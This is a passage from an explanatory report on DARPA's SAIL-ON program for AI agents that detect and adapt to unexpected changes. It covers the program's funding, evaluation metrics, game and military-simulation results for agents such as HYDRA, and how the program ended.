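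Other teams relied more on planning, in which a program uses an explicit model of its actions and their effects to choose what to do. Musliner and colleagues built OpenMIND, which responds to surprises by adjusting its planning model and goals. Charles River Analytics built Coltrane, which looks for the smallest changes to its model that would explain its observations. Holder and colleagues also describe HYDRA, which detects differences between its predictions and what happens, and a system by Goel and colleagues that combines planning with reinforcement learning and computer vision. Of the three teams whose Monopoly agents had been tested in GNOME when Kejriwal and Thomas wrote, two used methods such as planning and probabilistic reasoning instead of reinforcement learning.

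Federal Compass records 19 offers for the competition in which Kitware won its contract. It is unclear whether this figure covers the whole program or only TA2. If it covers the whole program, DARPA funded most of the teams that applied.

### What it cost

The total cost of SAIL-ON is unclear. DARPA's web page on the program, *SAIL-ON*, gives no budget. In the BAA, DARPA said that the size of each award would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available. It planned fewer awards in TA1 than in TA2. It would judge proposals on scientific merit, relevance to its mission and realistic costs, in that order of importance.

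A few awards are public. Kitware's contract had a ceiling of $6.9 million, of which DARPA had committed $4.9 million when Federal Compass compiled its undated summary. The gap could equally mean that DARPA declined an option or that the summary predates the last phase. The University of Maryland announced $2.5 million for its project with Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. Irvine was to receive $1.6 million over three and a half years, enough for one postdoctoral researcher and three PhD students. USC and Purdue had $1.2 million by July 2020, and Baker expected them to receive more as the program went on.

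These figures can't be added up to give even a rough total. Kitware's is a maximum, USC and Purdue's is an early allocation, and Irvine's is one partner's share of an SRI-led project whose full cost is unknown. The awards to most of the other teams are missing, as is the cost of the government's own work in TA3.

DARPA's fiscal 2020 budget request gives little idea of what SAIL-ON cost. In it, DARPA asked for $220.8 million for basic research in mathematics and computer science, up from $188.6 million the year before, but the pages for this area don't name SAIL-ON. The total also covers many other efforts, such as $27 million for research on human social systems and $17.5 million for World Modelers, a program to give early warning of catastrophes such as food shortages. DARPA's later budget books are more likely to give a separate figure, because most of the work took place after fiscal 2020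 ended.

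## What the tests found and how the program ended

### How a trial worked

SAIL-ON's evaluators tested agents in every domain much as the USC team did in its Monopoly tournaments. Each trial was a series of tasks, such as games or pictures to classify, with an unannounced change partway through. The tested agent could learn the normal version of the domain beforehand. A baseline agent, a strong program with no means of handling novelty, could do the same and then faced the same series of tasks. According to Holder and colleagues, the performance of both agents typically fell after the change. The baseline agent did not recover, while the tested agent was supposed to regain its old performance or exceed it.

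Musliner and colleagues explain that each agent started every trial afresh, so it could not carry over what it had learned about one novelty to the next.

The program used eight measures, three of them for detection. A trial was "correctly detected" if the agent reported a novelty only after the change. A report before the change was a false positive. The third measure was the number of tasks the agent needed to notice the change, counted only in correctly detected trials.

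The other five measures came from two formulas, both of which compare the agent (*α*) with the baseline agent (*β*). *P* is performance on the task, such as the percentage of games won, before or after the change:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change. Suppose the baseline wins 80 percent of its games before the change and 30 percent after, and the agent wins 60 percent after. The agent's NRP is 60/80, or 0.75, so it plays the changed game three quarters as well as the baseline played the normal one. Its PTI is 60/(60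 + 30), or 0.67, because it wins twice as often as the baseline after the change. A PTI of 0.5 means the two performed equally well. The program also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the tasks after the change, and PTI for the first and last tenths, to distinguish a quick recovery from a slow one.

Neither formula includes the agent's own performance before the change. In the example, an agent that had always won 60 percent of its games would get the same two scores as one that had fallen from 90 percent to 60. An agent that is better at Monopoly than the baseline can therefore have an NRP above 1 without adapting.

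Agents receive separate scores for identifying a change and responding to it, as DARPA had proposed in the BAA. The agent's experience of the change, which DARPA had planned as the main variable, is reflected only in the time to detection and the scores for the first and last tenths. None of the eight measures covers characterization, although DARPA had asked for agents capable of it. In the last phase, however, agents had to describe each novelty in a language they shared with the evaluation teams.

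An agent could also raise its detection score by guessing. Musliner and colleagues had given their agent a semi-random novelty detector for Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds. When they removed it, the agent had fewer false positives but also fewer correctly detected trials. In a tournament of 40 Monopoly games where the change comes after the ninth, for example, an agent that raises one alarm in a randomly chosen game has a 78 percent chance (31 in 40) of being right. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recognize novelty unless its false positive rate is low.

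### Results in the games

Each of the three major evaluations covered more of the novelty hierarchy than the one before. In the version that Chadwick and colleagues reproduce, the first phase covers new objects, the second adds agents, actions, relations and interactions, and the third adds the three kinds of complex phenomena. Holder and colleagues' retrospective lists lessons from the evaluations but no scores. Most of the available numbers come from teams writing about their own agents, and teams with good results had more reason to publish.

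One of the most detailed sets of scores is in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, by a team from Arizona State and Tufts universities. The USC team ran the tests and sorted the novelties into three types. Class novelties were new kinds of objects or actions. Attribute novelties were changes to values such as rents or the mortgage rate, and representation novelties were changes to the properties' positions or color sets.

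| Novelty | Detected (%) | Best competitor (%) | Games won (%) | Best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
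| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent won more games than its best competitor in every row except the one for hard class novelties. There it won 28.9 percent of its games and the competitor won 43.2 percent, even though the agent detected the change in 48 percent of trials, twice the competitor's rate. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent, so the agent had lost nearly all of its advantage. The competitor's detection and win rates may come from different teams, since the team best at detecting novelty may not have been the best at winning.

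With hard representation novelties, by contrast, the agent noticed the change in only a third of trials but won more often than in normal Monopoly. This is probably because of how it chose its moves. It looked one move ahead and estimated the value of the resulting position from its property, the rents it could expect to collect and pay, and its chances of completing a color set. It read many of these values from the game during play, so if a rent doubled, it could use the new rent in its next decision whether or not it reported a novelty. A new kind of action has no obvious place in such a calculation, which may be why the agent did so badly with hard class novelties. This is only a guess, because the evaluators kept those novelties secret.

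*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes another Monopoly agent that the USC team tested. The agent detected 73.8 percent of the hidden novelties, each in a single step, with no false positives. Its win rate did not always drop when it missed a novelty, so some of the missed changes probably did not require a different strategy.

By 2023 the scores were much higher. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent from Arizona State and Tufts. The USC team tested it on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. These novelties affected actions, interactions or relations, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent correctly detected the novelty in every trial in eight of the nine categories, and in 80 percent of trials in the ninth, hard relation novelties.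 It had no false positives.

The failures came from changes that show up only after a particular move. For example, a new rule might require a player to build on all the properties of a color at once. An agent that never completes the expensive green set cannot discover that the rule applies there.

The later agent's NRP was between 113 and 152 percent after the change. Thai and colleagues also applied the formula to the games before the change and got 122 to 150 percent, so most of the score reflects ordinary skill at Monopoly rather than adaptation. The largest fall was from 132 to 122 percent, with medium relation novelties. The baseline's win rate was 65 percent, so the agent's win rate fell from about 86 to 79 percent in that case.

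Such a small drop could mean that the agent adapted well or that the changes did little harm. To find out, Thai and colleagues ran their own tests with the agent's novelty handling switched on and off. Switching it on raised the agent's win rate from 76 to 83 percent in games with action novelties, from 68 to 82 percent with relation novelties, and from 73 to 90 percent with interaction novelties. Adaptation helped, but the agent won more than two thirds of its games without it.

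*NovPhy*, the Angry Birds testbed, deals with this problem by making sure that every novelty matters. It applies eight novelties to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, and pairs each changed task with a normal one that needs a different solution, so an agent that keeps using its old solution will fail. The *NovPhy* study, first published in 2023, compared human players with 11 agents: three that followed fixed heuristics, seven that used various kinds of learning, and one that acted at random. Humans did far better. Some agents that did well on normal tasks did much worse after the change, and the agents that adapted usually took longer than people. All of these agents date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap isn't evidence of how AI models from 2025 or 2026 would do.

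### What helped agents recover

Holder and colleagues concluded that how well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected novelty. The Monopoly scores support this conclusion. Some agents were robust without adapting, because their way of doing the task did not rely on whatever had changed. The CartPole agent, for example, kept its pole upright while using the wrong value for gravity. Musliner and colleagues thought that acting a little randomly would have helped their agent get around some obstacles without noticing them.

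An agent that experiments to find out whether the rules have changed uses moves that it could have used to win. If a change is harmless, the best response is to keep playing as before. Holder and colleagues say that agents must balance exploring a novelty against exploiting it.

Their second lesson was that characterization "did not significantly enhance an agent's ability to adapt". This is surprising, since one would expect knowing what has changed to help an agent choose a response. But Musliner and colleagues' agent, OpenMIND, often managed with very general tactics. For example, it stopped trying to break a block after repeated failures, and if it could see no pigs to shoot in Science Birds but the game was not over, it shot at anything.

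In his 2024 slides *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, Scheirer agrees that detection is not useful by itself, but he argues that an agent needs characterization to separate novelties that require a response from those that are only a nuisance. Thai and colleagues' method also makes practical use of characterization. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, normally $50, and has $477 left instead of the expected $450. The agent tries every possible fine, finds that only $23 fits, and uses the new figure when it plans.

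The two positions are compatible if "characterization" covers two different things. One is finding the value of the new fine, which corrects the agent's model and so can help the agent play. The other is reporting the type of change, such as an action novelty, which gives the planner almost no information it can use. Thai and colleagues switched detection, characterization and adaptation on and off together, so their experiment cannot show how much characterization contributed.

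The organizers' third lesson was that games and perception tasks are fundamentally different. An agent in a game can try something and see what happens, but an image classifier cannot experiment on a picture. It may group unfamiliar images together, but it needs somebody to tell it what they show, for instance by labeling some of them. Scheirer adds that no known way of representing data works for both kinds of task, and concludes that researchers can reduce an agent's dependence on its domain but not eliminate it. This is a serious limitation for a program meant to produce general methods. The scores above all come from games, so they are not evidence that the same methods would work on images.

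### The military test

The Navy and CUBRC researchers ran the military domain on SOLVE, CUBRC's system for running military simulators. Each trial, called a campaign, was a series of simulated battles. In the scenario with the fighter jet and the ammunition store, Chadwick and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for calling off the mission without losses, and nothing for failure, so an agent could earn partial credit by recognizing that something was wrong and turning back.

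*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, a 2024 conference paper by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, reports results for HYDRA, one of the program's agents. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station defended by surface-to-air missiles. The researchers introduced a novelty at a random point in each campaign of 20 battles. After every battle, HYDRA compared the outcome with its model's prediction. If the difference was too large, it searched for a small change to the model that would explain the outcome and used the revised model in the next battle.

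In the more realistic of two simulators, the baseline agent never destroyed the target after a novelty. HYDRA destroyed it in 71 percent of battles when the novelty was severe weather and in 64 percent when an enemy target became harder to destroy. When the enemy's missiles gained a longer range, HYDRA succeeded in only 9 percent of battles, although its aircraft survived in 64 percent. In another test, a site that the aircraft must not hit appeared close to the target, and the right response was to abort. The baseline agent destroyed the protected site every time, while HYDRA did so in 5 percent of battles.

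HYDRA also raised false alarms in two of the four tests, in 22 and 17 percent of cases. In those tests, it destroyed the target in 78 and 83 percent of battles before the novelty appeared, while the baseline always did. Each pair of figures adds up to 100, which suggests that HYDRA failed its mission in the same battles in which it raised false alarms. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA's model did not yet account for all the normal randomness in the simulator.

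In the simpler simulator, HYDRA always detected the novelty, usually after one lost battle. When advanced enemy jets appeared, it sometimes succeeded despite wrongly concluding that the ground missiles had a longer range. It kept its aircraft farther from the missiles and happened to avoid the jets as well. This is good evidence for the organizers' view that an agent can adapt without characterizing a novelty correctly, though a different flight path might have exposed the mistake.

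A more basic weakness is that people chose which parts of the model HYDRA could change. They limited it to bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the toughness of enemy targets. Without such a limit, the search would have taken too long. But these parts closely match several of the novelties in the tests, so HYDRA was partly recovering from kinds of surprises its designers had prepared it for. It also learned only between battles, and Chao and colleagues left adaptation during a mission to future work.

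They call the system a prototype and describe the work as a step toward deployment. Neither they nor Holder and colleagues report that any military service put a SAIL-ON agent into use.

### The end of the program

SAIL-ON finished in 2023, roughly on schedule. By then it had held its three major evaluations and built its military domain, so it appears to have run its full course. DARPA has marked the program "now complete" on its web page and no longer maintains the page.

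DARPA has a SAIL-ON repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the program published many of its results, according to Holder and colleagues. Other results appeared at a 2022 symposium on AI for open worlds, which included 22 papers. In 2025 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on the subject, introduced by Holder and colleagues' retrospective. Four of the issue's eight research papers came from SAIL-ON teams. Three of these describe agents, including HYDRA, and the fourth is about NovPhy.

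It is unclear whether a later DARPA program took up the work. Neither DARPA's page nor the 2025 introduction names a successor. The introduction discusses Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, a DARPA program in which AI systems learn from one another's experience, but only as related research.
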